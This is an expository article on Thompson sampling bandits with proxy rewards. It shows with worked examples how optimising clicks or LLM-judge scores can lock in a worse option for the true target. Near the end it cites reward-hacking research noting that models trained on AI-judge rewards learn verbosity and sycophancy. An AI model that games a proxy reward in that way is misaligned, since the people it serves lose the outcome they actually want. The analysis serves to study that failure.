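# Thompson sampling with misspecified rewards: what a regret bound does and does not guarantee

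## Thompson sampling, regret and proxy rewards

Thompson sampling is a method for choosing repeatedly among several options while learning which is best. William R. Thompson proposed it in 1933 for medical trials, where a doctor must assign a treatment to each arriving patient and wants both to treat that patient well and to learn which treatment works. Qu, Namkoong and Zeevi (2025), in *A Broader View of Thompson Sampling*, recount that the method stayed obscure through the twentieth century and regained attention around 2010, after experiments showed that it often matched or beat established algorithms. Russo, Van Roy and colleagues (2017), in *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling*, list Microsoft, Google, LinkedIn, Twitter, Netflix and Adobe among the companies that have used it.

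Thompson sampling is appealing partly because theorists have proved upper bounds on its regret, the reward it loses by having to learn which option is best. These bounds apply to the reward the algorithm receives, which in practice is often a proxy, such as a click in place of a satisfied customer or a language model's score in place of a human verdict. If the proxy's top-ranked option isn't the one the operator would want, the same proof guarantees that the algorithm converges on the wrong option.

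### The bandit problem

The formal setting is the multi-armed bandit, named after a slot machine with several levers, or arms, each with its own unknown payout rate. In each of T rounds, the algorithm plays one of K arms and observes a reward from that arm alone. Playing a poorly known arm may provide information that increases later rewards (exploration), while playing the arm that has done best so far probably gives a higher reward now (exploitation).

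Suppose a news service shows each new visitor one of three recommendation layouts. It records whether the visitor clicks a recommended article and whether they still use the service 60 days later. The service expects 100,000 visitors, so the number of layouts is K = 3 and the number of rounds is T = 100,000. The rates in this example are invented.

| Arm | Click rate (ν_a) | 60-day retention rate (μ_a) |
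|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.08 |

The click is the proxy reward, the only signal the algorithm receives, and its mean for arm a is ν_a. Retention is the target outcome, which the operator wants to raise, and its mean is μ_a. A click measures whether a layout caught the visitor's attention within a few minutes, but not whether the visitor found the service worth returning to, which is what retention measures. Arm 1 is the proxy-best arm and arm 2 is the target-best arm.

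### One round of Thompson sampling

The algorithm starts with a prior, a probability distribution over each arm's unknown click rate. For rewards of 0 or 1, the usual choice is the Beta distribution. Beta(α, β) is defined on the interval from 0 to 1, has mean α/(α + β), and becomes narrower as α + β grows. Beta(1, 1) is the uniform distribution, under which every click rate is equally likely. If an arm starts with this prior and then gets S clicks and F visits without a click, its posterior (the distribution updated on the data) is Beta(S + 1, F + 1).

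Suppose that after 160 visitors, arm 1 has 30 clicks in 100 plays, arm 2 has 10 in 40 and arm 3 has 4 in 20. The posteriors are Beta(31, 71), Beta(11, 31) and Beta(5, 17), with means of about 0.304, 0.262 and 0.227. The next round goes as follows.

1. The algorithm draws one click rate at random from each posterior. Say the draws are 0.29, 0.33 and 0.21.
2. It plays the arm with the highest draw, here arm 2, although arm 1 has the higher posterior mean.
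3. It observes whether the visitor clicks.
4. It updates the posterior of the arm it played. A click turns Beta(11, 31) into Beta(12, 31) and raises the mean to 0.279; no click turns it into Beta(11, 32) and lowers the mean to 0.256. The other two posteriors stay as they were.

The draw in the first step is a plausible click *rate*, not a simulated click. Russo and colleagues stress the difference because readers often confuse the two. Since the algorithm draws each arm's rate from the posterior and plays the arm with the highest draw, it plays each arm with a probability equal to the posterior probability that the arm is best. In the tutorial's example, two arms have 600 and 400 successes in 1,000 plays each, and a third has 2 successes in 5 plays. Thompson sampling plays them with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18. The second and third arms have similar estimated rates, but only the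 third could still plausibly be the best.

A greedy rule always plays the arm with the highest estimated mean, so it never tries an arm just to learn more about it. Russo and colleagues simulated the greedy rule and Thompson sampling ten thousand times on arms with success rates of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. The greedy rule sometimes settled on an inferior arm permanently. Two early successes on the 0.7 arm are enough to cause this, because the untried arms keep their prior mean of 0.5 and the rule never plays them. Thompson sampling avoids getting stuck because an arm with a wide posterior occasionally produces a high draw.

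Some rewards are scores between 0 and 1 instead of yes-or-no events. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) describes the standard adaptation for these scores. For a score of 0.7, the algorithm flips a coin that lands heads with probability 0.7, then records a success for heads or a failure for tails. The mean reward stays the same, so the Beta updates still apply.

### Regret and three guarantees

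Regret compares the algorithm with someone who knew the best arm from the start. Write ν_best for the highest mean reward, Δ_a = ν_best − ν_a for the gap of arm a, and N_a for the expected number of times the algorithm plays arm a in T rounds. Expected regret is then

R(T) = Σ_a Δ_a · N_a,

the sum over all arms of the loss per play times the number of plays. In the example each play of arm 2 costs 0.05 expected clicks and each play of arm 3 costs 0.10. Playing arm 3 throughout would cost 10,000 clicks, the most that any policy can lose here. A regret that grows more slowly than T means that the average loss per round shrinks towards zero.

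The sharpest of the standard bounds applies to a fixed set of arms followed over a long time. Agrawal and Goyal (2012), in *Further Optimal Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling*, proved that for every ε > 0

R(T) ≤ (1 + ε) · Σ_a Δ_a · ln T / KL(ν_a, ν_best) + O(K/ε²),

where the sum runs over the suboptimal arms and the O-term stays constant as T grows. Kaufmann, Korda and Munos (2012), in *Thompson Sampling*, reached the same leading term by a different proof. Both results start from uniform Beta(1, 1) priors and assume 0-or-1 rewards, though Agrawal and Goyal's analysis extends to any rewards between 0 and 1. Each arm's reward distribution must stay fixed, successive rewards must be independent, and the algorithm must see each reward immediately after the play.

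KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how easily data can tell two distributions apart. It is zero when they are identical and grows as they separate. For two success rates p and q,

KL(p, q) = p · ln(p/q) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

The bound rests on a formula for how often Thompson sampling plays a suboptimal arm a, which in the long run is about ln T / KL(ν_a, ν_best) times. A rough argument explains the formula. After n plays of arm 2, the probability that a draw from its posterior exceeds arm 1's rate of 0.30 falls roughly as e^(−n·KL). Once this probability is about 1/T, the expected number of further plays of arm 2 in the remaining rounds is at most about one. Setting e^(−n·KL) = 1/T and solving for n gives ln T / KL.

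With T = 100,000, ln T is about 11.5. KL(0.25, 0.30) is about 0.0062 and KL(0.20, 0.30) about 0.0257, so the formula gives about 1,870 plays of arm 2 and 450 of arm 3. Arm 1 receives the remaining 97,700 or so, and the regret is about 138 clicks. These are leading terms for large T, and an actual run will differ. Because plays of arm 2 grow logarithmically, a second 100,000 visitors would add only about 112 plays of that arm, the layout with the best retention.

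Lai and Robbins proved in 1985 that no algorithm can explore much less than this if its regret grows more slowly than every power of T, whatever the arms' means. In the long run, such an algorithm must play each suboptimal arm at least ln T / KL times on average. A few disastrous runs can dominate an average, but Han (2026), in *Thompson sampling*, showed that the *typical* number of plays follows the same logarithmic rate for a version of the algorithm with normally distributed rewards, so the formula describes ordinary runs too. Han also found that when two arms tie for the highest mean, their shares of the rounds do not settle at fixed values even in the long run, and different runs may favour different arms.

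The logarithmic bound becomes useless when two arms are nearly equal. With click rates of 0.300 and 0.299, the formula gives more than four million plays of the worse arm in a run of 100,000 rounds. The actual damage is small, since even 100,000 plays of that arm would cost only 100 clicks. A second theorem by Agrawal and Goyal covers such cases:

R(T) ≤ O(√(K·T·ln T)).

This is a worst-case bound, so its hidden constant is the same for every set of arms, however close their means. The other assumptions are as before. The square root arises because two limits apply to the regret. Telling apart two arms with gap Δ takes on the order of 1/Δ² plays, each adding Δ to the regret, which gives a total of about 1/Δ. The total also can't exceed Δ·T. These limits are equal when the gap is about 1/√T, where the regret is about √T. For any algorithm there are arms on which regret reaches the order of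 √(K·T), so Thompson sampling is within a logarithmic factor of the best possible worst case.

The third guarantee averages over the prior. Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling*, imagined that nature draws the arms' reward distributions from the very prior that the algorithm uses, and proved that regret averaged over those draws satisfies

R(T) ≤ √(Γ · H(A*) · T).

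A* is the best arm, which is random because the reward distributions are. H(A*) is its entropy, −Σ_a P(A* = a) · ln P(A* = a), which measures the initial uncertainty about which arm is best. It is zero when the prior makes the best arm certain and at most ln K, reached when every arm is equally likely to be best. Γ is an upper limit on the information ratio, which for a single round is the square of the expected regret divided by the information the round is expected to yield about A*. *Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning and Satisficing Thompson Sampling* (2017) describes this ratio as roughly a cost per bit of information.

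The proof starts from the definition of the ratio, which implies that the expected regret of a round is at most √(Γ · information gained in that round). The information gained over all rounds cannot exceed H(A*), the initial uncertainty about the best arm. Summing the square roots over T rounds with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives the bound. Russo and Van Roy also showed that Γ never exceeds K/2 when rewards span a range of at most 1. For three arms with uniform priors, Γ ≤ 1.5 and H(A*) = ln 3, so the total regret over 100,000 rounds averages at most 406 clicks. This average is over all triples of click rates that the prior might produce, so it does not cap the regret for the particular triple 0.30, 0.25 and 0.20.

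Entropy makes the bound depend on prior knowledge, unlike the other two bounds. If old data already make one arm the likely winner, H(A*) is small and so is the bound on regret. The bound becomes weak when there are very many arms and little prior knowledge. Dong and Van Roy (2018), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis for Thompson Sampling with Many Actions*, pointed out that the entropy can then grow without limit. They replaced it with the smaller amount of information needed to find an arm that is nearly the best.

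### Contextual bandits

Most deployed recommenders have some information about a visitor before they choose, such as the device or the time of day. A contextual bandit uses this information, called the context. The best arm may depend on the context, so regret compares each round's choice with the best arm for that round's context. Thompson sampling changes little. It draws a complete set of model parameters from the posterior and plays the arm that would be best for the current context if those parameters were true. For 0-or-1 outcomes, Neu, Olkhovskaya and colleagues (2022), in *Lifting the Information Ratio*, proved a prior-averaged regret bound of √(2·K·T·ln N), where N is the number of parameter settings that the prior allows. The bound holds even if an adversary picks the contexts, provided the adversary does not know the true parameters. To prove it, they had to measure information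 about the parameters instead of about the best arm, because learning which arm is best in one context may reveal nothing about which is best in another.

### Whose mean the theorems bound

Every mean in these theorems is a mean of the observed reward. Agrawal and Goyal define an arm's mean as the expected value of the reward that the algorithm sees after playing it. Russo and Van Roy allow the algorithm to observe richer outcomes, but they assume that the function turning outcomes into rewards is "fixed and known". An outcome that never enters the reward appears nowhere in the proofs. The news service feeds its algorithm clicks, so the three theorems bound its proxy regret, the expected clicks lost compared with always playing arm 1. Bounding its true regret, the expected retained visitors lost compared with always playing arm 2, takes a further argument about how clicks relate to retention.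 A wrong prior or a wrong assumption about the reward's distribution is another fault, called model misspecification, which can occur even when the reward is exactly the one the operator intended.

The assumption of immediate feedback pushes operators towards proxies. Retention takes 60 days to observe, and by then the service may have shown layouts to most of its 100,000 visitors. In experiments that Agrawal and Goyal cite, Thompson sampling was more robust to delayed feedback than its competitors, probably because its random draws keep it from sticking with an early mistake while results are pending. But until it receives some rewards, it can only choose by its prior. The delay is longer in medicine. A trial that aims to improve five-year survival cannot use survival to choose a treatment for next week's patient, but a blood-pressure reading or a tumour scan arrives in time.

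Other targets leave no record, however long the operator waits. A video service wants to know whether viewers were glad they watched what it recommended, but it logs only clicks and minutes watched. Even when outcomes are recorded, the operator must choose which one to count as a success. In the banner-advertising example of Russo and colleagues, a success may be either a click on the advertisement or a sale of the item. The algorithm runs the same way with either definition, but the best advertisement may differ.

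Cost is the usual reason for using a proxy in automated scoring. In *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence*, Ao, Chen and colleagues (2026) consider a firm that wants to compare ways of running its customer support, using transcripts as evidence. A supervisor may be able to review only a few dozen of the thousands of calls each day. A language model can score them all, at an illustrative cost of $0.01 per score against $0.20 per human review, so 10,000 transcripts cost $100 instead of $2,000. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) similarly favors model judges for scale, cost and speed, but human reviewers for awareness of bias and subjective nuance.

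The proxy score can be systematically biased. Ao and colleagues give the example of a judge that favours long answers whether or not they are correct. They write the expected score as the expected human verdict plus a bias that may differ between arms and between cases. Averaged over cases, this is the proxy bias b_a = ν_a − μ_a, which is defined whenever the proxy and target share a scale. If every arm has the same bias, the ranking of the arms doesn't change. But if a support script that produces long answers gains 0.10 from the judge's bias and a script that produces shorter answers gains nothing, the first can outscore the second even when the second is better. Collecting more scores then only makes the firm more confident in the wrong choice.

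## What a regret bound implies for the target outcome

Proxy regret and true regret both depend on how often the algorithm plays each arm. They differ only in what each play costs. Write μ_best for the highest mean target outcome and D_a = μ_best − μ_a for the target gap of arm a. As before, Δ_a is the proxy gap and N_a is the expected number of plays in T rounds. Then

R_proxy = Σ_a Δ_a · N_a and R_true = Σ_a D_a · N_a.

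The formula for true regret assumes that the mean target outcome of a play depends only on the arm. For the news service, this means that the layout one visitor sees does not affect whether the next visitor stays. The theorems on Thompson sampling bound R_proxy, which limits how often the algorithm plays any arm that looks inferior on the proxy. The effect on R_true depends on how the target gaps relate to the proxy gaps.

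### When the proxy-best arm is the wrong arm

Call the proxy-best arm p, and assume that no other arm ties with it. The link to true regret takes three steps.

1. The plays add up to T, so arm p receives all the rounds that the other arms do not: N_p = T − Σ_{a≠p} N_a.
2. Putting this into the formula for true regret gives R_true = D_p · T − Σ_{a≠p} (μ_a − μ_p) · N_a. The first term is the loss from playing p in every round. The sum is what the operator gets back, in target outcome, from the rounds in which the algorithm explores other arms.
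3. Let ρ be the largest value of (μ_a − μ_p)/Δ_a among the other arms, which is the most target outcome that a play can gain per unit of proxy reward given up. The sum in step 2 is then at most ρ · R_proxy.

Together these steps give

R_true ≥ D_p · T − ρ · R_proxy.

If p is not the target-best arm, D_p is positive and the first term grows in proportion to T, while logarithmic proxy regret means the second term grows only like ln T. A matching upper bound follows in the same way, so logarithmic regret on the proxy implies linear regret on the target, equal to D_p · T up to a logarithmic term.

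The argument applies beyond Thompson sampling to any algorithm whose proxy regret grows more slowly than T, including one with only a square-root bound. Any such algorithm ends up losing D_p of the target outcome per round. To serve the operator well, an algorithm would have to play the target-best arm in nearly every round. Its proxy regret would then grow linearly, which counts as failure by the measure the theorems use.

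### The three-arm example

For the news service, arm 1 is p and D_p = 0.10 − 0.04 = 0.06. The play-count formula ln T / KL gives the following result for 100,000 visitors.

| Arm | Expected plays | Proxy gap | Clicks lost | Target gap | Retained visitors lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97,685 | 0 | 0 | 0.06 | 5,861 |
| 2 | 1,868 | 0.05 | 93 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 447 | 0.10 | 45 | 0.02 | 9 |
| Total | 100,000 | | 138 | | 5,870 |

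The identity in step 2 gives the same total: 6,000 − 0.06 · 1,868 − 0.04 · 447 ≈ 5,870. The service keeps about 4,130 visitors, when it could have kept 10,000 by always showing layout 2. No policy can lose more than 6,000, so Thompson sampling's loss is within about 2 per cent of the maximum.

Simple policies that learn nothing do better on retention.

| Policy | Clicks lost | Retained visitors lost |
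|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling on clicks | 138 | 5,870 |
| Always arm 1 | 0 | 6,000 |
| A random arm each round | 5,000 | 2,667 |
| Always arm 2 | 5,000 | 0 |
| Always arm 3 | 10,000 | 2,000 |

Random choice loses fewer than half as many retained visitors as Thompson sampling does. It also has the same proxy regret as always playing arm 2, the best policy for retention, since both lose 5,000 clicks.

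The expected loss in retention per visitor grows as the algorithm learns. With identical priors, the first visitor sees each layout with probability one third, so the expected click rate is 25 per cent and the expected retention rate is 7.3 per cent. As the posteriors narrow, the click rate rises towards 30 per cent and retention falls towards 4 per cent. By the same formula, the algorithm would lose about another 8 clicks and 5,992 retained visitors over a second 100,000 visitors.

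The play counts in this calculation are leading-order approximations. Kaufmann and colleagues' finite-time bound replaces ln T with ln T + ln ln T, which adds 21 per cent for a run of this length. It also multiplies the count by 1 + ε and adds constants that can be large. With ε = 0.1, one constant is about 3,100 plays for arm 2, which is more than the leading term. In practice, the leading term can be much more accurate than the bound guarantees. In simulations with ten arms and 20,000 rounds, Kaufmann and colleagues found that the average regret of Thompson sampling and other asymptotically optimal algorithms was close to the leading term, and sometimes below it.

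These errors have little effect on the retention estimate, because all the exploration together saves only 130 visitors. If the algorithm explored twice as much as the formula predicts, true regret would still be 5,740. The lower bound also gives a threshold that does not depend on the formula. Here ρ is 0.06/0.05 = 1.2, so true regret is at least 6,000 − 1.2 · R_proxy. Any algorithm that loses fewer than about 2,780 clicks must therefore retain fewer visitors than random choice does, and this threshold is roughly twenty times the proxy regret expected of Thompson sampling.

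### Why a faster learner can do worse

Step 2 also shows that when an algorithm learns the proxy faster, each play it moves from arm a to arm p changes true regret by μ_a − μ_p. In the example, true regret rises by 0.06 for each play moved from arm 2 and by 0.04 for each play moved from arm 3.

For comparison, the older algorithm UCB1 plays the arm with the highest upper confidence bound, which is the arm's average reward so far plus a margin that shrinks as the arm is played more. Kaufmann and colleagues quote its guarantee, which allows slightly more than 2 · ln T / Δ_a² plays of each suboptimal arm, plus a constant. This is only an upper limit, but a learner that did play each suboptimal arm 2 · ln T / Δ_a² times would play arm 2 about 9,210 times and arm 3 about 2,300 times. It would lose 691 clicks, five times as many as Thompson sampling, but its true regret would be about 5,355, and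 it would keep about 515 more visitors than Thompson sampling.

If no arm has a lower target mean than the proxy-best arm p, and the faster learner plays each of the other arms no more often than the slower learner does, then the faster learner does at least as badly on the target as the slower one. It does strictly worse if at least one of the arms it plays less often has a higher target mean than p.

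Abandoning an arm quickly can help the service if the arm is worse than p on both measures. If arm 3's retention rate were only 0.01, each avoided play of it would retain 0.03 more visitors on average. The condition on each arm's plays also matters, because lower total proxy regret alone does not imply higher true regret. Suppose one learner plays arm 2 for 2,000 rounds and never plays arm 3, while another plays arm 2 for 500 rounds and arm 3 for 1,000. With the original rates, the first learner loses 100 clicks and the second loses 125. The first also has lower true regret, 5,880 against 5,930, because it explores only arm 2, the better layout.

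Han studied versions of Thompson sampling that replace the normal distribution of the random draws with another one. When the new distribution has thin enough tails, the number of plays of suboptimal arms in a typical run can grow arbitrarily slowly. If the news service used such a variant to maximize clicks, a typical run would come even closer to the maximum loss of 6,000. The average over runs can differ from the typical run, since a few very bad runs may dominate it. A run that settled on arm 2 would do badly on clicks but very well on retention.

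### When both rewards share a best arm

Now suppose that layout 1 retained 12 per cent of its visitors, with all other rates unchanged. Arm 1 would be best by both measures. Its target gap D_p would be zero, the linear term would vanish, and only plays of the other arms would cost anything. Writing each arm's contribution as (D_a/Δ_a) · Δ_a · N_a gives

R_true ≤ max_{a≠p} (D_a/Δ_a) · R_proxy.

The ratio D_a/Δ_a is the target outcome lost per unit of proxy reward lost when the algorithm plays arm a. Under the changed retention rate, it is 0.02/0.05 = 0.4 for arm 2 and 0.04/0.10 = 0.4 for arm 3. Because the ratios are equal, true regret is exactly 0.4 times proxy regret, or about 55 retained visitors over the whole run. If layout 1 retained 11 per cent, the ratios would be 0.2 and 0.3, the bound would be 41 retained visitors, and the play-count formula would give 32.

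The bound is exact when all the ratios are equal, as they always are with only two arms. It is too large to be useful when a tiny proxy gap accompanies a large target gap. For example, if two layouts have click rates of 0.300 and 0.299 and retention rates of 0.10 and 0.04, the same layout is best on both measures, but the ratio is 60. An algorithm that divided 100,000 visitors evenly between them would lose 50 clicks and 3,000 retained visitors. The worst-case bound of Agrawal and Goyal therefore has no general counterpart for the target. Their bound holds however close the arms are because choosing the worse of two nearly tied arms loses little proxy reward, but that choice may lose a great deal of the target.

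An exact tie is worse, because no amount of data then favours either arm. If layouts 1 and 2 both had a click rate of 0.30 and kept their original retention rates, the loss would depend on the share of visitors who saw layout 1. Han found that this share can differ between runs, so one deployment could lose far more than another with identical settings.

In a contextual bandit, the comparison applies to each context separately. A proxy may be highest for the right arm when visitors are on phones and for the wrong arm when they are on desktops. An algorithm that learns the proxy well in both contexts will then have small true regret on phones and linear true regret on desktops.

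Two rewards that share a best arm can still disagree about policy changes made on the way to it. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a pair of rewards hackable if some change of policy raises the expected value of one and lowers that of the other. In a bandit, a policy is a set of probabilities for playing the arms. The paper proves that, when all random policies are allowed, a pair is unhackable only if both rewards rank every policy identically or one of them is constant. For a bandit, identical rankings require ν_a = c · μ_a + d for some positive c, which means all the ratios are equal.

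Two rewards can fail this test even if they rank the arms in the same order. Suppose the three layouts had retention rates of 0.12, 0.11 and 0.04, and click rates of 0.30, 0.25 and 0.20. Always playing arm 2 yields 0.25 clicks and 0.11 retained visitors per round. Playing arm 1 with probability 0.52 and arm 3 with probability 0.48 yields 0.252 clicks but only 0.082 retained visitors. An operator who compares two algorithms by their clicks while both are still learning could therefore pick the one that retains fewer visitors, even though both will eventually settle on arm 1. Skalse and colleagues stress that hackability does not guarantee that hacking will occur. When the two rewards share a best arm, the ratio bound still limits the total loss in retention.

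### When the bias varies little between arms

An operator may not know whether the best arms coincide, but may know roughly how large the proxy's errors are. This is enough for a different bound, provided that proxy and target are on one scale, as when a language model and a human reviewer both score the same transcripts between 0 and 1. Let B = max b_a − min b_a be the spread of the proxy bias b_a = ν_a − μ_a, and let t be the target-best arm. For every arm a,

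D_a = μ_t − μ_a = (ν_t − ν_a) + (b_a − b_t) ≤ Δ_a + B.

The inequality holds because ν_t cannot exceed the highest proxy mean and no two biases differ by more than B. Multiplying by N_a and summing over the arms gives

R_true ≤ R_proxy + T · B.

Suppose a judge overrates every support script by between 0.02 and 0.05. The spread is 0.03, so over 10,000 calls the firm loses at most 300 successful calls beyond the proxy regret. A judge that overrated every script by exactly 0.20 would be less accurate but would add no loss, since its spread would be zero.

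The linear term disappears if B is smaller than the target gap of every arm except the target-best one. The target-best arm then leads each other arm a on the proxy by at least D_a − B. Since this is positive, both rewards share a best arm and the ratio bound applies. The ratio for arm a is at most D_a/(D_a − B), which is 2.5 for a target gap of 0.05 and a spread of 0.03.

When B is larger than some target gap, the bound can be nearly tight. For example, two scripts might satisfy human reviewers in 60 and 57 per cent of calls. If the judge scores the better script correctly and overrates the other by slightly more than 0.03, the worse script scores higher on the proxy. Over a long enough run, the algorithm almost always chooses the worse script and loses 0.03 per call, which is almost the whole spread. No general bound that uses only the spread can therefore have a constant below 1 in front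 of T · B.

For the news service, the differences between click rate and retention rate are 0.26, 0.15 and 0.12, so their spread is B = 0.14 and the bound is 138 + 14,000 retained visitors. This bound is useless because no policy can lose more than 6,000. It is this large partly because clicks and retained visitors are different units, even though both rates lie between 0 and 1. Multiplying all click rates by a positive constant c leaves their ranking unchanged, so the analyst may use c · ν_a in the bound and choose the c that makes it smallest. In the version of the example where layout 1 retains 12 per cent, c = 0.4 reduces the spread to zero and gives the same 55 visitors as the ratio bound. With the original rates, the rescaled bias of layout 1 exceeds that of layout 2 by 0.06 + 0.05c, so the spread is above 0.06 for every positive c and no rescaling brings the bound below 6,000.

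### Published bounds with an error term

Several published theorems have the same form as the spread bound, which adds a penalty for error to the regret under the algorithm's own estimates. *Generator-Mediated Bandits* (Brooks, Durham and colleagues, 2025) proves one for health apps that send messages written by a language model. The algorithm chooses a prompt, the model writes a message, and the user's response supplies the reward. The paper's method, GAMBITTS, first predicts features of the message, such as its optimism, from the prompt, and then predicts the reward from those features. In one version, the designers estimate the first step before launch by running the language model many times. Errors in that estimate give the algorithm a wrong mean reward for each prompt.

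Let ε be an upper limit on the KL divergence between the estimated and the actual distribution of message features, for every prompt and context. The theorem is

R_true ≤ O(R_est + T · √(ε · T)),

where R_est is the regret that the algorithm would have if the estimated distribution were correct. Both regrets are averages over a prior. The theorem covers any contextual bandit algorithm that acts on the estimated rewards, but it requires a finite number of contexts, bounded mean rewards and reward noise without heavy tails. The chosen features must also capture everything in a message that affects the reward.

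The proof compares the real world with an imagined one in which messages follow the estimated distribution. The divergence between the two worlds is at most ε in each round and at most ε · T over a run. Pinsker's inequality, which converts KL divergence into a difference in probabilities, then implies that the probability of any event in the run's history differs between the two worlds by at most √(ε · T/2). If mean rewards lie between −M and M, regret is at most 2 · T · M, so moving from the imagined world to the real one can add about T · M · √(2 · ε · T) to expected regret. The theorem bounds the divergence of the estimate from the truth, but the proof uses the divergence of the truth from the estimate. KL divergence is not symmetric, so anyone applying the result should check the direction that the proof uses.

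For a fixed ε, the penalty grows like T^1.5, faster than regret can grow. With M = 1 and 100,000 rounds, it exceeds the maximum possible regret once ε reaches 0.00002. When the reward depends linearly on the features, Brooks and colleagues show that the penalty does no harm if ε is at most (σ · d/T)², where σ measures the reward noise and d is the number of features. With σ = 1, d = 5 and the same 100,000 rounds, this limit is 2.5 billionths.

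The extra factor of √T arises because the regret guarantee holds only in the imagined world. If an algorithm had a guarantee for its plays in the real world, the spread bound would apply directly. Pinsker's inequality limits the error in each mean reward to M · √(2ε), so the spread is at most 2M · √(2ε). At ε = 0.00002, the penalty over 100,000 rounds would be about 1,265 instead of 200,000.

GAMBITTS also differs from the news service in that it observes the real reward after every message, and only its model of the messages is wrong. The theorem does not cover the case where the designers choose the wrong features, but Brooks and colleagues simulated it, using data from a 2023 study of medical interns to set realistic reward levels. The simulated reward depended only on a message's optimism, while the algorithm tracked a different feature. Its regret rose as that feature's correlation with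 optimism fell, and at low correlations it did worse than ordinary Thompson sampling.

*Approximation Theory Based Methods for RKHS Bandits* (2020) analyses a modified form of Thompson sampling for rewards that are only approximately linear in known features. If the linear model is off by up to ε, the regret bound includes a penalty of order T · ε, ignoring factors that depend on the size of the problem. The modified algorithm widens the distribution of its random draws as ε increases, so it explores more when its model is less accurate. The designer has to supply ε in advance.

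An error term can grow more slowly than T when the algorithm sees some true outcomes. *Correlation-Aware Contextual Bandits with Surrogate Rewards for LLM Routing* (Sridhar, Mahdavi and colleagues, 2026) studies a router that sends each query to one of K language models. The router observes the true reward of the model it chose and receives predicted rewards for m others. The paper assumes that each prediction equals the true mean plus a fixed bias for that model and zero-mean random noise of at most ε_n. For linear rewards, the error adds a term of order ε_n · √(T · K²/(m + 1)) to the regret bound, ignoring logarithmic factors.

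This term grows only with √T because random noise largely cancels over many rounds, whereas a fixed bias does not. Sridhar and colleagues handle the bias separately, by subtracting a running estimate of it from each prediction. The router estimates the bias by comparing the predictions with a reward model that it fits partly to true rewards. The news service's algorithm receives only clicks, so it cannot estimate the bias of each layout. If the service ran four times as long, an error term like the router's would double, while T · B would quadruple.

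## How errors in the reward change which arm is chosen

In the long run, Thompson sampling plays the arm with the highest mean reward almost every time, however small its lead. An error in the reward therefore changes the final choice only if it gives a different arm the highest mean. The table shows what the news service's algorithm would choose if it learned from faulty records of 60-day retention instead of clicks.

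| Fault in the records | Arm 1 | Arm 2 | Arm 3 | Final choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.08 | Arm 2 |
| Every rate is 0.05 too high | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.13 | Arm 2 |
| Half of all retained visitors are missing | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.04 | Arm 2 |
| One record in ten is wrong, at random | 0.132 | 0.180 | 0.164 | Arm 2 |
| Arm 1's rate is 0.07 too high | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.08 | Arm 1 |

### Errors that leave the best arm in place

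A constant offset adds the same amount to every arm's mean, as when a language-model judge scores every support script 0.05 higher than a human reviewer would. A positive rescaling multiplies every mean by the same factor. For example, if half of the visitors to each layout block the cookie that identifies them when they return, every recorded retention rate falls by half. Neither error changes the order of the arms. But the halved rates are closer together, so by the formula ln T / KL the algorithm would play arms 1 and 3 about twice as often over the same run.

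Zero-mean noise doesn't change any arm's mean reward, but the algorithm needs more plays to estimate that mean. For example, a judge might score the same transcript 0.6 on one run and 0.8 on the next, when a human reviewer would give it 0.7. For normally distributed rewards, the required number of plays is proportional to the variance, so noise that doubles the variance also doubles the plays needed.

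If one in ten yes-or-no records is wrong at random, an arm with retention rate μ_a has a recorded rate of 0.1 · (1 − μ_a) + 0.9 · μ_a = 0.1 + 0.8 · μ_a, so the errors both shift and rescale the rates. The ranking stays the same, but the formula gives about three times as many plays of arm 1 and 2.7 times as many of arm 3. If more than half of the records were wrong, the multiplier on μ_a would be negative and the ranking would reverse.

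### Bias that differs between arms

Arm-dependent bias can change the winner. Let t be the target-best arm. Another arm a overtakes it on the proxy when μ_a + b_a > μ_t + b_t, which means

b_a − b_t > D_a.

Errors in the reward change which arm is chosen when they favor the worse arm by more than the target gap. Clicks overstate retention by 0.26 for layout 1 and by 0.15 for layout 2. The difference of 0.11 exceeds the retention gap of 0.06, so layout 1 is chosen even though layout 2 has higher retention.

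The algorithm's choice of arm changes abruptly as the error grows. If the retention records overstated arm 1 by 0.059, the algorithm would eventually settle on arm 2 and lose nothing per round, but at 0.061 it would settle on arm 1 and lose 0.06 per round. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar jump in problems where each action also affects the situations that follow. The researchers moved a proxy reward gradually away from the true reward, and the trained policy switched to a different extreme once the angle between the two rewards passed a critical value. In 19.3 per cent of their experiments, stronger optimisation of the proxy first raised the true reward and then lowered it.

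An automated judge's preferences about style can lead it to favour particular arms. Ao and colleagues suggest that a judge might overrate support procedures that hand customers over quickly, even when these create more work later, and underrate triage notes that are clinically correct but unusually terse. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) add in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that a model trained on an AI judge's verdicts picks up the judge's blind spots and linguistic biases. They list verbosity and sycophancy (the habit of agreeing with the user) among the traits that such rewards encourage.

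A short measurement window favours arms whose effects come early. Suppose a shop compares two offers by the orders that new customers place within 60 days. A welcome discount brings 50 orders per 1,000 customers, 40 of them in the first week. A loyalty scheme brings 80, but only 20 in the first week. If the shop counts only the first week, the discount wins by 40 to 20. In orders per customer, the short window biases the discount by −0.01 and the loyalty scheme by −0.06, and the difference of 0.05 exceeds the target gap of 0.03. An algorithm that learns from the full 60 days can make the same mistake if it counts customers who haven't ordered yet as failures.

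### Bias that affects only some users

The bias may also vary with the context, so that the arm with the highest proxy reward is the wrong choice for only some users. Suppose the news service has withdrawn layout 1, and 30 per cent of its visitors use phones. Layout 2 has a click rate of 0.25 on every device. Layout 3 places its links where a thumb rests, so accidental taps raise its click rate to 0.27 on phones, compared with 0.17 on desktops. Retention is 0.10 for layout 2 and 0.08 for layout 3 on both phones and desktops.

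An algorithm that ignores the visitor's device compares average click rates of 0.25 and 0.20 and settles on layout 2, which is the better layout for everyone. A contextual bandit learns that phone users click more on layout 3 and shows it to them. Over 100,000 visitors, it would retain about 600 fewer than the simpler algorithm. Context helps when the proxy ranks the arms correctly in each group, but it also lets the algorithm exploit errors in the proxy that would otherwise disappear in the average.

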